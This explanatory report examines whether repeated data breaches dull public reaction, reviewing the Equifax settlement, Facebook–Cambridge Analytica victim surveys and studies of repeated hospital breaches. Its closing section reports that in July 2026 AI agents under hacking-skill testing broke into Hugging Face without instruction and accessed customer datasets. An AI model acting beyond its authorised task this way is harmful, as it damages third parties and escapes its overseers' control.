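| Fund for victims' benefits, legal fees and administration | $380.5 million |
| Extra money for victims' out-of-pocket losses, if needed | up to $125 million |
| Extra cost if all 147 million victims signed up for monitoring | potentially $2 billion |
| Required spending on information security | at least $1 billion |
| Separate settlement with shareholders | $149 million |

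The first three amounts come from the court's *Final Order of Approval of Settlement and Certification of Settlement Class* (2020). The security spending figure comes from Top Class Actions, and the shareholder settlement figure comes from the law firm BLB&G. The widely reported total of $671 million also covers investigations by federal agencies and 48 states.

The $380.5 million fund comes to about $2.60 per victim, which is small compared with what identity theft can cost one person. The required spending on security may matter more. Equifax states in *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* that it has completely overhauled its security program, though this is its own assessment.

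Equifax had to pay even though victims could not leave it, but the amount depended partly on how many of them claimed credit monitoring. The settlement could have cost $2 billion more if everyone had signed up. Only about 2 percent did, so Equifax avoided nearly all of that cost.

### Whether the law replaced customer pressure

Hydari and colleagues describe how notification laws are supposed to make companies more careful, through fear of losing customers and fear of lawsuits. Equifax had little reason to fear losing customers, because the people affected could not leave. Customer pressure can also be weak where people are free to leave, because customers usually can't tell which company has better security, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues argue. If legal pressure works well enough, the public's apparent fatigue may do less harm than it seems to.

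*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) compares states before and after each passed a notification law, using breach reports from 2005 to 2019. It finds no significant effect on the number of breaches or records exposed, even where residents gained the right to sue.

These estimates of no effect are less precise than Vaaler and Greenwood claim. For the number of breaches, their coefficient of −0.039 and p-value of 0.736 imply a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −23 to +21 percent. For laws with a right to sue, the same calculation gives −43 to +120 percent, so the study could have missed even a fall of 40 percent.

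Comparing states is also difficult because the laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. Starting in 2003, a retailer in Alabama with customers in California had to comply with California's law, 15 years before Alabama passed its own. If that retailer improved its security in 2003, Alabama's later law would appear to have had no effect.

*Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The study covers 4,622 organizations that had a breach between 2005 and 2016. Where the law let affected consumers sue, each organization had an estimated 0.054 fewer further breaches per year, which the paper describes as a reduction of up to 50 percent.

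That percentage is unreliable. Buckman and colleagues divide 0.054 by 0.108, which they call the average number of later breaches. But 0.108 is the constant in their regression, and their summary statistics give an average of 0.036. The estimated reduction of 0.054 is larger than that average, and no organization can have fewer than zero breaches. The same method gives a reduction of about 20 percent when they account for the size of the earlier breach, and about 37 percent when they allow for a trend over time. All three estimates suggest that the right to sue helped, but they don't establish by how much. The study provides little evidence about government fines, since the stricter sanction it measures is the right to sue.

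Other research suggests that notification laws have some effect on companies. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found significantly fewer breaches at companies after these laws took effect. The companies were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite a study of about 214,000 companies, which found that after California passed its law, companies with headquarters there updated their web server software one to four weeks earlier than others. Faster updates are a direct sign of better security that doesn't depend on how many breaches companies report.

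The effect of a notice may also depend on who receives it. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* summarizes research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent. Basic disclosure rules and rights to sue had only small effects. A regulator can investigate a breach even if most victims ignore their notices, so requiring companies to notify regulators could remain effective despite considerable public fatigue.

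Kesari also found that laws requiring notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4 percent. Breach fatigue could explain this, if too many unimportant notices led people to ignore the important ones. But the extra notices could also have prompted more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

Vaaler and Greenwood's results on identity theft are similarly ambiguous. The laws appeared to reduce its scale between 2005 and 2010, but not over the full period to 2019. People may have stopped acting on the letters as they became routine, thieves may have found other ways to use stolen data, or the comparison may have become less informative once nearly every state had a law.

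## Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, 2018: victims surveyed for six months

Unlike Equifax's victims, Facebook's users could close their accounts, but anyone who left would lose touch with friends they could reach only there. In April 2018 Facebook told users whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which profiles were harvested, had affected them. Researchers could then track the attitudes of confirmed victims for six months and test whether people who had been through an earlier breach reacted less than those who had not.

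### How one quiz reached 87 million profiles

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app that offered users a personality test. About 270,000 people downloaded it, according to Facebook's deputy general counsel (Grewal, 2018, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*). They agreed to let the app see parts of their own profiles, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends. Kogan's app took the friends' names, profile pictures, birthdays, current cities and page likes. Facebook put the total number of people affected at up to 87 million (Schroepfer, 2018, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*), or about 320 for each person who downloaded the app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that the number of friends was lower, at 50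 to 65 million.

Grewal wrote that the app could see only friends whose privacy settings allowed it. FTC (2019) alleged that the settings were deceptive because even people who chose the most restrictive ones could have their data shared with their friends' apps, unless they also opted out on a separate page.

Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to the FTC, an algorithm turned the data into personality scores, which the firm matched with US voter records to target advertising. Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed the data on. It removed the app and made everyone involved certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the users. The Guardian and The New York Times broke the story in March 2018.

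Facebook insisted that this was not a data breach, because nobody had broken into its systems and the app's users had consented. But the users' friends had not consented, and Kogan had no permission to give the data to a political consultancy. Personal data held by Facebook had reached people with no authority to have it, which is what matters to a victim.

### Victims and other users in April

On April 9, 2018, Facebook put a link at the top of every user's News Feed to a page where they could check whether Cambridge Analytica might have their data. For *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (2026), Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues had surveyed American Facebook users on the two days before. Between April 24 and 27, they asked the same people to look up their status and then surveyed them again. Of the 380 who completed both surveys, 104 were victims and 276 were not.

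The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' attitudes changed. All answers were on seven-point scales. The effect size in the last column is the effect divided by the standard deviation of answers in the first survey.

| Attitude | Victims, before and after | Other users, before and after | Effect of being a victim (standard error) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
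| Intention to keep using Facebook | 4.78, 4.65 | 4.74, 4.84 | −0.24 (0.11) | −0.14 |
| Trust in Facebook | 3.61, 3.39 | 3.65, 3.66 | −0.23 (0.10) | −0.17 |
| Belief that Facebook failed its obligations | 4.63, 4.75 | 4.68, 4.21 | +0.58 (0.16) | 0.36 |
| Sense of violation (anger, frustration) | 3.80, 3.79 | 3.66, 3.24 | +0.41 (0.14) | 0.23 |
| Sense of belonging on Facebook | 4.52, 4.24 | 4.33, 4.42 | −0.36 (0.12) | −0.27 |
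| Anxiety about using Facebook | 3.39, 3.64 | 3.52, 3.62 | +0.16 (0.13) | 0.10 |

All the effects except the one on anxiety are statistically significant, but most are small. The effect on trust is equivalent to about one victim in four marking the scale one point lower while everyone else's answers stayed the same. By the benchmarks Schlackl and colleagues use, only the effect on the belief that Facebook had failed its obligations is medium-sized.

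The gap opened because the other users' sense of violation fell, while the victims' did not rise. Schlackl and colleagues suggest that everyone was forgetting the scandal until the notice reminded the victims of it. Relief could also explain the gap, since the other users had just learned that Cambridge Analytica did not have their data.

As in the Home Depot study, any loss of trust common to both groups cancels out, including any from the three weeks of scandal before the first survey. The estimates measure only the extra effect of learning that one was personally a victim. Some participants may have learned this minutes before they answered.

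People react more strongly to imagined breaches than to real ones. The online appendix to *Reactions by actual data breach victims over time* cites an experiment in which people read about a bank that had lost customer data, and estimates that the effect on trust was four to five times as large as in the Facebook survey. Part of that difference arises because the experiment compared a breached bank with an unbreached one, while Facebook's victims and non-victims were judging the same company.

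The fall in victims' intention to keep using Facebook depends heavily on the 27 victims who had logged in to the app themselves. When Schlackl and colleagues kept only the other 77, whose data had leaked through a friend, the effect shrank from −0.24 to −0.14 and was no longer significant. The effect among the 27 must therefore have been around −0.5.

The sample contains 27 such people, which is surprisingly many. Facebook had about 222 million users in the United States, so a random sample of 380 would be expected to contain fewer than one of the 270,000 people who downloaded the app, even if all of them were American. The researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace for small paid online tasks, and people who take surveys there may also be unusually likely to take personality tests. Schlackl and colleagues consider the sample representative because 27 percent were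 victims, close to the 31.5 percent among all American users. The similar percentages are weak evidence of this if many people in the sample became victims in a different way from most American victims.

### The same people in November

The third survey took place from November 2 to 9, about six months after the notices. Only 183 of the 380 people gave usable answers, including 52 of the victims. The table shows the effect of being a victim for these 183 people in late April and in November, compared with their answers before the notices.

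| Attitude | Effect in late April | Effect in November (standard error) | 95 percent interval in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to keep using Facebook | −0.28 | +0.36 (0.20) | −0.03 to +0.75 |
| Trust in Facebook | −0.29 | +0.11 (0.16) | −0.20 to +0.42 |
| Belief that Facebook failed its obligations | +0.58 | +0.31 (0.24) | −0.16 to +0.78 |
| Sense of violation | +0.48 | +0.10 (0.20) | −0.29 to +0.49 |
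| Sense of belonging on Facebook | −0.48 | 0.00 (0.17) | −0.33 to +0.33 |
| Anxiety about using Facebook | +0.08 | −0.08 (0.21) | −0.49 to +0.33 |

None of the November effects is statistically significant, and Schlackl and colleagues conclude that the differences between victims and other users had disappeared. The evidence for this is fairly good for trust, belonging and the intention to stay, where the intervals exclude effects as large as those in April. Victims were, if anything, keener than other users to stay. The evidence is weaker for the belief that Facebook had failed its obligations, because the estimate was still about half its April size and the interval easily includes the full April effect. People may go back to trusting and using a service as much as other users do while still thinking that it wronged them.

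The victims' reaction faded only in the sense that their attitudes came to match those of other users, whose trust in Facebook was below the midpoint of the scale in April and no higher in November. Nobody had surveyed these people before the scandal, so the study cannot show whether Facebook regained the trust it had lost. Nobody surveyed them between late April and November either, so the difference between victims and other users may have lasted for weeks or for months.

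In the spending studies, exposed customers soon went back to their old habits, but they could have been as angry as before. Schlackl and colleagues found that victims' negative attitudes also faded on most measures.

### The test of earlier breaches

Most researchers who study breach fatigue can only guess whether people have been through earlier breaches. Schlackl and colleagues asked participants in the first survey whether they had ever experienced a data breach, then estimated the effect of being a victim of the Facebook breach separately for those who had and those who hadn't.

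| Attitude | No earlier breach (standard error) | Earlier breach (standard error) | t-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to keep using Facebook | −0.30 (0.14) | −0.17 (0.18) | 0.6 |
| Trust in Facebook | −0.21 (0.14) | −0.26 (0.15) | 0.2 |
| Belief that Facebook failed its obligations | +0.46 (0.21) | +0.73 (0.26) | 0.8 |
| Sense of violation | +0.35 (0.18) | +0.48 (0.21) | 0.5 |
| Sense of belonging on Facebook | −0.41 (0.17) | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.5 |
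| Anxiety about using Facebook | +0.26 (0.17) | +0.04 (0.18) | 0.9 |

People who had been through an earlier breach reacted at least as strongly as those who had not on measures of trust, violation and failed obligations. Schlackl and colleagues take this as a sign that fatigue does not dull people's attitudes. But only people without an earlier breach became significantly less willing to stay on Facebook. The researchers see this as consistent with breach fatigue, and suggest that people who have been through several breaches come to terms with them and know they are unlikely to leave.

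That contrast does not hold up, because the two effects do not differ significantly from each other:

t = (0.30 − 0.17) / √(0.14² + 0.18²) = 0.13 / 0.23 ≈ 0.6

A gap of this size would often arise by chance if earlier breaches made no difference. The same is true of every other row in the table, including those that seem to be evidence against fatigue.

The test also had little power to detect a difference. With a standard error of 0.23, the true gap would have to be about 0.64 points (2.8 × 0.23) for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The whole effect of being a victim on the intention to stay was only 0.24, so even if earlier breaches had eliminated that reaction entirely, the researchers would probably have missed it.

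The two column headings may also be swapped. The printed results list 414 observations for people without an earlier breach, which at two surveys each makes 207 people. But elsewhere Schlackl and colleagues state that 207 participants had experienced an earlier breach and 173 had not, and the average answer to that question, coded 1 for yes and 2 for no, fits those numbers. If the headings are swapped, people with an earlier breach became less willing to stay, and people without one reacted more strongly on trust, violation and failed obligations. Each apparent sign of fatigue would then become a sign of its absence, and vice versa. The t-values would not change, so the study would still have found no reliable difference.

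The question gave identity theft and a lost wallet as examples of a breach, and it did not cover how many breaches people had experienced or how recently. Someone who lost a wallet ten years ago was therefore counted the same as someone who had received five breach notices since January.

### Why attitudes might recover

Schlackl and colleagues considered two theories from social psychology. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they think. A user who resents Facebook but stays to keep in touch with her friends can relieve the discomfort by deciding the breach wasn't so serious. According to self-perception theory, people with no strong opinion work out what they think partly by observing what they do. A user who notices he still checks Facebook every evening may conclude that he didn't mind the breach very much.

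Both theories predict that attitudes will recover. If dissonance drives the recovery, it should be strongest among users who feel locked in, because their behavior conflicts with their feelings. If self-perception drives it, the attitudes of users who could easily leave should recover as well.

To separate the two, the researchers ran an experiment with 653 people and an imaginary social network called SocialNet. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that most of their friends used only SocialNet and that they had shared many photos and messages there. The others read that they had few connections on it and could reach their friends elsewhere. Everyone then read a breach notice modeled on Facebook's and answered questions like those in the first study.

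Participants read the notice again and answered a second time. One group did this about three days later and read that a week had passed since the breach. The other group did it about ten days later and read that six months had passed.

| Attitude | Locked-in participants compared with the others, first survey | Change by the second survey, not locked in | Change by the second survey, locked in |
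|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to keep using SocialNet | +1.21 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| Trust in SocialNet | +0.45 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Belief that SocialNet failed its obligations | −0.54 | −0.15 | +0.09 |
| Sense of violation | −0.43 | −0.25 | +0.08 |
| Sense of belonging on SocialNet | +0.61 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety about using SocialNet | −0.47 | −0.15 | +0.12 |

The recovery over time came mainly from people who could easily leave. Their sense of violation fell and their intention to stay rose, both by statistically significant amounts. Locked-in participants did not become less angry. The two groups' changes also differed significantly on violation, anxiety and failed obligations, which is evidence against dissonance as the cause of the recovery. Schlackl and colleagues therefore favor self-perception as the explanation.

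The researchers think dissonance took effect earlier. Locked-in participants viewed SocialNet more favorably on all six measures from the start, perhaps because they had persuaded themselves to think better of it as soon as they read the notice. They also reported feeling more conflicted about staying (2.89 against 2.33) and somewhat more uncomfortable (2.82 against 2.59), and these feelings had not eased by the second survey.

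The favorable start has a more ordinary explanation. The text that created lock-in also described a network full of the participant's friends and photos, and most people would like such a network better than one they hardly used, with or without a breach. Every group that read about SocialNet also read about the breach, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 1.21-point gap in intention to stay existed before the notice. The reports of conflict are better evidence of dissonance, although a person can feel torn about staying without changing her mind about the company.

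The evidence for self-perception is also indirect. Participants had not used SocialNet between the two surveys, so they had no behavior of their own to observe. Schlackl and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate self-perception without data on what people do. They rule out habituation because the second survey reminded everyone of the breach, but a weaker response to a second reading of the same notice is what habituation would look like. Stronger evidence against habituation is that locked-in participants also read the notice twice and did not calm down.

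People who imagined that six months had passed showed no detectably greater recovery than people who imagined a week, and the researchers infer that most of the recovery happens within days. But imagining six months leaves out the ordinary use of the site from which people would draw their conclusions if self-perception theory is right.

Schlackl and colleagues looked for the same pattern among real Facebook users, treating heavy use as a rough sign of lock-in. Between April and November, heavy users' intention to stay recovered less than light users'. But this comparison included 35 victims, and it was the only one of 12 to pass the usual threshold for significance.

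Interviews with 21 victims a year after the breach give a better sense of what lock-in is like. All but one planned to keep using Facebook. One said they would leave if a competitor had even 30 percent of Facebook's users. Another had stayed away for a couple of days after each news report, then gone back to see what friends were posting. A third reasoned that a free service must be selling its users' data and accepted that as how the world is now, which sounds like resignation. Others did not feel trapped and thought the breach too minor to matter. Data on who stayed on Facebook would not distinguish between these people.

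### Investors and the regulator

Facebook lost $50 billion in market value in the two days after the news, and its shares later fell to 20 percent below their earlier price amid worries about new regulation, Business Insider reported. By May 10 the shares had regained their last price before the scandal, $185.09, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018). This contradicts Schlackl and colleagues, who write that the shares went on falling for several months. By July 6 the shares stood at a record $203.23, Shoot (2018) reported in *Facebook Stock Closes at $203, an All-Time Record High*. None of these prices is adjusted for the rest of the market.

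Facebook's strong financial results that spring are also weak evidence of how angry users were. First-quarter revenue was up 49 percent, according to Associated Press' *Facebook shares bounce back to pre-scandal level* (2018), but the scandal broke only two weeks before the quarter ended. Evidence conflicts on whether users left. Schlackl and colleagues cite market researchers who estimated that Facebook had lost 15 million users in the United States, while Facebook reported continued growth.

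The government's response came later and lasted longer. In July 2019, 16 months after the story broke, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which the FTC called almost 20 times the largest earlier penalty anywhere for a privacy or data security violation. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, so the penalty equaled about 33 days of sales. It was also a tenth of the market value Facebook had lost in two days, so investors who sold in the first week had, in hindsight, overestimated the cost.

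Besides the Cambridge Analytica breach, the $5 billion settlement covered charges that Facebook had misled users about facial recognition and had used phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. It requires an independent privacy committee on the company's board. For 20 years, Facebook must also document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and report it to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it.

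The victims' extra anger was slight, so users' attitudes can't have done much to bring this about. *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (Sabherwal, 2026), by one of the researchers, argues that consumers' reactions alone may fail to discipline companies that handle data badly. The regulator responded differently to repeated misconduct. In 2012 the FTC had put Facebook under an order that barred it from deceiving users about their privacy, and the central charge in 2019 was that Facebook had broken that order. Facebook's earlier conduct thus became part of the case against it, whereas most of its users had probably never heard of the order.

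## Repeated breaches at US hospitals: losses that add up where patients can choose

The Facebook survey was too small to show whether people who have experienced an earlier breach react less to a new one. A study of American hospitals seems to show the opposite of fatigue. Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, found that a new breach did not drive patients away within a year, but that hospitals with more breaches over the previous three years lost patients where patients had other hospitals to choose from. This is the best-known evidence that reactions to breaches can build up, but few of the hospitals had several breaches and the estimated losses are implausibly large, both of which weaken the evidence.

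### Matching hospitals with and without a breach

Federal law makes hospital breaches unusually visible. The HITECH Act of 2009 requires healthcare providers to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If a breach affects more than 500 people, providers must also tell the media and the Department of Health and Human Services, which lists it on a website nicknamed the Wall of Shame.

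Nearly seven in ten of the 1,228 patients surveyed for TransUnion's *Nearly Seven in 10 Patients Would Avoid Healthcare Providers* said they would avoid a provider that had suffered a breach. The question was hypothetical, and TransUnion is a credit bureau that sells breach services.

Kwon and Johnson counted actual visits. Breached hospitals tend to be large teaching hospitals in cities, so comparing them with all other hospitals would be misleading. Kwon and Johnson therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated each hospital's probability of a breach from characteristics such as its size, software and earlier breaches, then paired each breached hospital with one that had almost the same estimated probability but no breach.

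The researchers started with 4,098 acute-care hospitals and 500 breaches between 2007 and 2013, and matched 406 breached hospitals with 355 others. They then compared year-to-year changes in the logarithms of outpatient visits and admissions. The table shows the estimated effects, with standard errors in parentheses. Earlier breaches are those in the previous 36 months.

| Hospital's share of its local market | New breach: outpatient visits | New breach: admissions | Each earlier breach: outpatient visits | Each earlier breach: admissions |
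|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 761 hospitals | +0.13 (0.12) | −0.02 (0.10) | −0.27 (0.12) | −0.62 (0.10) |
| Below 1.4% | +0.31 (0.32) | +0.14 (0.18) | +0.13 (0.33) | −0.04 (0.19) |
| 1.4% to 17.5% | +0.06 (0.17) | −0.02 (0.18) | −0.43 (0.19) | −0.99 (0.19) |
| Above 17.5% | −0.02 (0.04) | −0.03 (0.03) | −0.07 (0.05) | +0.01 (0.03) |

Only the middle group, which Kwon and Johnson call the competitive market, has significant losses. For admissions, the gap between this group and each of the others is much larger than chance would explain (t-values of 3.6 and 5.3). The gaps for outpatient visits are less certain (t-values of 1.5 and 1.8).

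### Losses too large to believe

A coefficient of −0.99 is too large to read directly as a percentage. It means that a mid-sized hospital with one earlier breach would have lost about 63 percent of its admissions within a year, relative to a hospital with none (1 − e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.63). Few hospitals could survive such a loss, so patients' choices can't plausibly account for all of it. Part of the drop may come from changes in what the records counted as one hospital.

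Hospital finances don't show losses on this scale either. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (Lee and Choi, 2021) followed California hospitals from 2012 to 2016 and measured value added, which is operating revenue minus the cost of supplies and similar inputs. Compared with the breach year, value added was 0.5 percent lower after one year, 1.7 percent higher after two and 2.5 percent higher after three. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the 95 percent interval for the third year runs from about −2 to +7 percent. Lee and Choi infer that patient demand did not respond to breaches.

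That inference is slightly too strong, because Lee and Choi's model holds spending on staff constant. A hospital that lost patients and cut its staff to match would look more stable in the model than it was. But these staff cuts could hide only part of a large loss. Kwon and Johnson's estimate for all hospitals implies a 46 percent fall in admissions after one earlier breach. If value added and staff spending had both fallen by that proportion, Lee and Choi's model would still have shown a fall of about 22 percent.

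### Whether patients keep count

A hospital losing more patients with each breach doesn't rule out fatigue, even though its patients seem to be responding to the repeated breaches in a way that habituated people wouldn't. In these invented examples, the losses are percentages of a hospital's original patients.

| Pattern | Lost after each breach | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 10%, 6%, 3% | 10%, 16%, 19% |
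| Steady reaction | 6%, 6%, 6% | 6%, 12%, 18% |
| Growing reaction | 2%, 6%, 10% | 2%, 8%, 18% |

The total rises in every row. Fatigue would make the later additions smaller, but Kwon and Johnson assume in their model that every earlier breach has the same effect.

Their sample could hardly have shown whether the added losses shrank with each further breach. The printed averages and standard deviations imply that only about 20 of the 761 hospitals had two or more earlier breaches. The estimate therefore mostly compares hospitals that had one earlier breach with hospitals that had none. It could reflect a delayed reaction to a single breach, since many patients have no reason to choose a hospital until they next need one.

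A better test of fatigue would compare how many patients a new breach drives away at hospitals with and without an earlier breach. About a quarter of the hospitals in each matched group had an earlier breach, so a rough version of this test was possible. But Kwon and Johnson estimated the effects of new and earlier breaches in separate models, so their results don't provide this comparison.

The matching also supports the finding of losses less than it seems to, because it only made hospitals with a new breach similar to hospitals without one, and that comparison showed no effect. The losses appeared in the comparison between hospitals with and without earlier breaches, which were not matched. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for differences such as size and teaching status, but this protects less well than matching against the possibility that hospitals with earlier breaches were already in decline.

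The data also predate the years when healthcare breaches became most frequent. Kwon and Johnson's sources list 735 healthcare breaches over seven years. By December 12, 2025, healthcare organizations had reported 471 hacking incidents to the federal government that year, not counting other kinds of breaches (Southwick, 2025, *Cybersecurity and hospitals*). Patients who reacted to a second breach in 2012 might not react to one now.

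### Patients who stayed away after one breach

Two studies that followed patients more closely found that they reacted sooner. *The impact of healthcare data breaches on patient hospital visit behavior* used three years of visit records from 12 California hospitals. A breach reduced visits by 4.65 percent on average, according to *Study*, a summary by Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare providers. The reduction was greater after large breaches and those caused by employees, and smaller among patients with more chronic conditions, for whom missing care was riskier.

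This is compatible with Kwon and Johnson's study, which found no short-term effect. Its 95 percent interval for the change in admissions after a new breach runs from about −19 to +19 percent, so it could easily have missed a 5 percent fall. Annual totals also make brief reactions look smaller. If visits fall by 10 percent for three months and then recover, the annual total falls by only 2.5 percent. Ahn (2022) therefore used quarterly data from Florida in *Three essays on data breaches and hospital operations*.

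The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. In California the effect faded and was no longer significant after a year, whereas Kwon and Johnson found no effect in the first year but large losses associated with older breaches. If the California result is typical, patients mostly return, and a second breach would add little to the effect of the first unless it came soon afterwards.

The reaction lasted longer in Seattle, where Ke, Wang and Foutz studied a breach at University of Washington Medicine using 11.4 billion location records from about a quarter of the city's population. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers*, 77 percent of consumers reduced their visits by 18 percent, and the effect persisted after 10 months. Some 9 percent switched providers, 20 percent spread their visits among several,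 and 9 percent withdrew from care.

The 18 percent figure is not the average effect on all patients, since the other 23 percent may have visited as often as before or more often. The study also found a stronger effect on people who needed more healthcare, while the California study found a weaker effect on the chronically ill. Both found that some patients reacted even though changing hospitals is difficult. Neither result shows whether those patients would have reacted more or less to another breach.

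### Poor management, slower care and mergers

Patients may leave a hospital that has repeated breaches for reasons unrelated to the breaches. A badly managed hospital might both lose laptops and keep people waiting for appointments. Comparing changes over time would largely remove this problem if the service had always been equally poor, but if it was getting worse, researchers would wrongly blame the breaches for the loss of patients. Lee and Choi found that breached and unbreached hospitals had similar financial trends before the breaches, which is evidence against a general decline, but no hospital in their sample had more than one breach.

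The security measures hospitals add after a breach could also drive patients away, since new logins and checks can slow doctors down. A study of 3,025 hospitals, 311 of them breached, linked such measures to slower heart care and higher mortality, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Report Suggests Augmented Security Following a Data Breach Contributes to Increase*.

Chen, Chou and Peng (2025), in *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality*, found the reverse at 12 Florida hospitals. After breaches, emergency patients waited about half an hour less for admission, and the share of heart attack patients who died in the hospital fell by one percentage point. The breached hospitals had also improved their information technology. Because the evidence is mixed, slower care is a doubtful explanation for lost patients. People having heart attacks rarely compare hospitals anyway, and someone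 booking a routine scan is unlikely to know how quickly the emergency department works.

Mergers fit the delayed losses better. In *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, Clement (2023) found that the probability of a breach was about 3 percent for hospitals that would merge later and 6 percent for those within a year of closing a deal. Attackers may notice the publicity before the deal, and joining two computer systems creates new weaknesses afterwards. A merged hospital may then move departments to another site or report its patients differently. Its admissions could therefore fall sharply a year or two after a breach even if no patient objected to it. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for the number of hospitals in each group, but not for whether a hospital had just merged.

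Some attacks reduce visits by leaving a hospital unable to treat people. Healthcare Dive reports that after ransomware attacks in California, emergency visits and admissions fell by more than 8 percent in the first week and 16 percent in the second, while nearby hospitals had more emergency visits. The drop over those two weeks equals about a quarter of one week's admissions, or less than half a percent of a year's. Outages therefore can't explain much of a loss that lasts for months, and they don't explain why the reaction to breaches by employees is larger.

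### How much choice patients need

Kwon and Johnson argue that patients punish repeated breaches only where they have a real choice. This is plausible for the hospitals with the largest market shares, whose patients may have no suitable alternative covered by their insurance, but less so for the smallest. A hospital with less than 1.4 percent of its local market must have many competitors, yet its earlier breaches had no detectable effect. Kwon and Johnson suggest that small hospitals' breaches get little media coverage. If so, patients need both an alternative and a way to hear about the breach to punish a hospital, and notification letters may not be enough.

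In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) studied about 200 breaches from 2006 to 2011 and found that hospitals in more competitive markets had more breaches. If competition let patients punish careless hospitals, it should have given those hospitals more reason to protect data. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. The index is 2,000 for five equal hospitals (5 × 20²) and 2,500 for four (4 × 25²). Each additional 100 points was associated with 5 percent fewer breaches, so the four-hospital market would have about 23 percent fewer breaches per hospital than the five-hospital market. Gaynor and colleagues suggest that competing hospitals shift money from data protection to things patients can see.

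Hospitals seem to worry about losing patients after a public breach. Choi and Johnson (2019) found in *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* that advertising spending was 64 percent higher after a breach. Patients attracted by the advertising could hide the departure of others, as with Coupang's new customers.

Patients who stay can also protect themselves by telling their doctors less. According to *Understanding the Influence of Data Breaches on Patients’ Willingness to Share* (2026), earlier research established that breaches make patients less willing to share new health information, which can lead to worse care. Visit counts don't capture this reaction, which may be most common where patients can't go elsewhere.

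### Why Home Depot looked different

Home Depot stores with a Lowe's nearby lost no more visits than other stores, even though their customers had an easy alternative. For a single breach over a short period, this agrees with Kwon and Johnson, who found no significant effect of a new breach in any group of hospitals. The results appear to conflict because Kwon and Johnson also linked earlier breaches to losses where patients could choose between hospitals. The Home Depot records end within three months of the disclosure, too soon to show a delayed reaction or a response to a second breach.

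Customers could sensibly ignore one breach and react to the next. Suppose 2 percent of organizations are careless and have a 20 percent chance of a breach each year, while the rest have a 2 percent chance. After one breach, the probability that an organization is careless is

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.17

After one breach, the chance of a breach the following year rises from 2.4 to 5 percent. After breaches in two consecutive years, the probability that the hospital is careless is 0.67, and the chance of another breach is 14 percent. The second breach is more alarming because a single breach could have been bad luck. In Kwon and Johnson's data, each earlier breach roughly doubled a hospital's odds of having another, which supports the idea that past breaches are informative.

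This would mean that patients raise their estimate of the risk, unlike investors, who grow calmer as they lower theirs. People may learn both that breaches in general do little harm and that a particular organization can't be trusted. The stakes are also higher for a medical history than for a card number.

Researchers could test whether both results are right by following individual patients through two breaches at the same hospital and comparing those who live near another hospital covered by their insurance with those who don't. They would need to exclude hospitals that merged between the breaches. If more patients with a nearby alternative left after the second breach than after the first, repetition would have strengthened their reaction. If they left only after the first, or if the losses disappeared once merged hospitals were excluded, little evidence would remain that losses add up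 with repeated breaches.

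## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: reaction after years of AI incidents

AI incidents, like hospital breaches, now happen often enough for people to grow used to them, so even a serious one might draw little reaction. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Officials, journalists and AI companies reacted strongly, but much of the public seems not to have noticed.

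The direct harm was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). People reacted mainly to what the incident implied about future AI systems.

### From disclosure to lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
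| July 27 | The chipmaker Nvidia launches a security alliance of more than 40 organizations |
| July 29 | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI |
| August 3 | Leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

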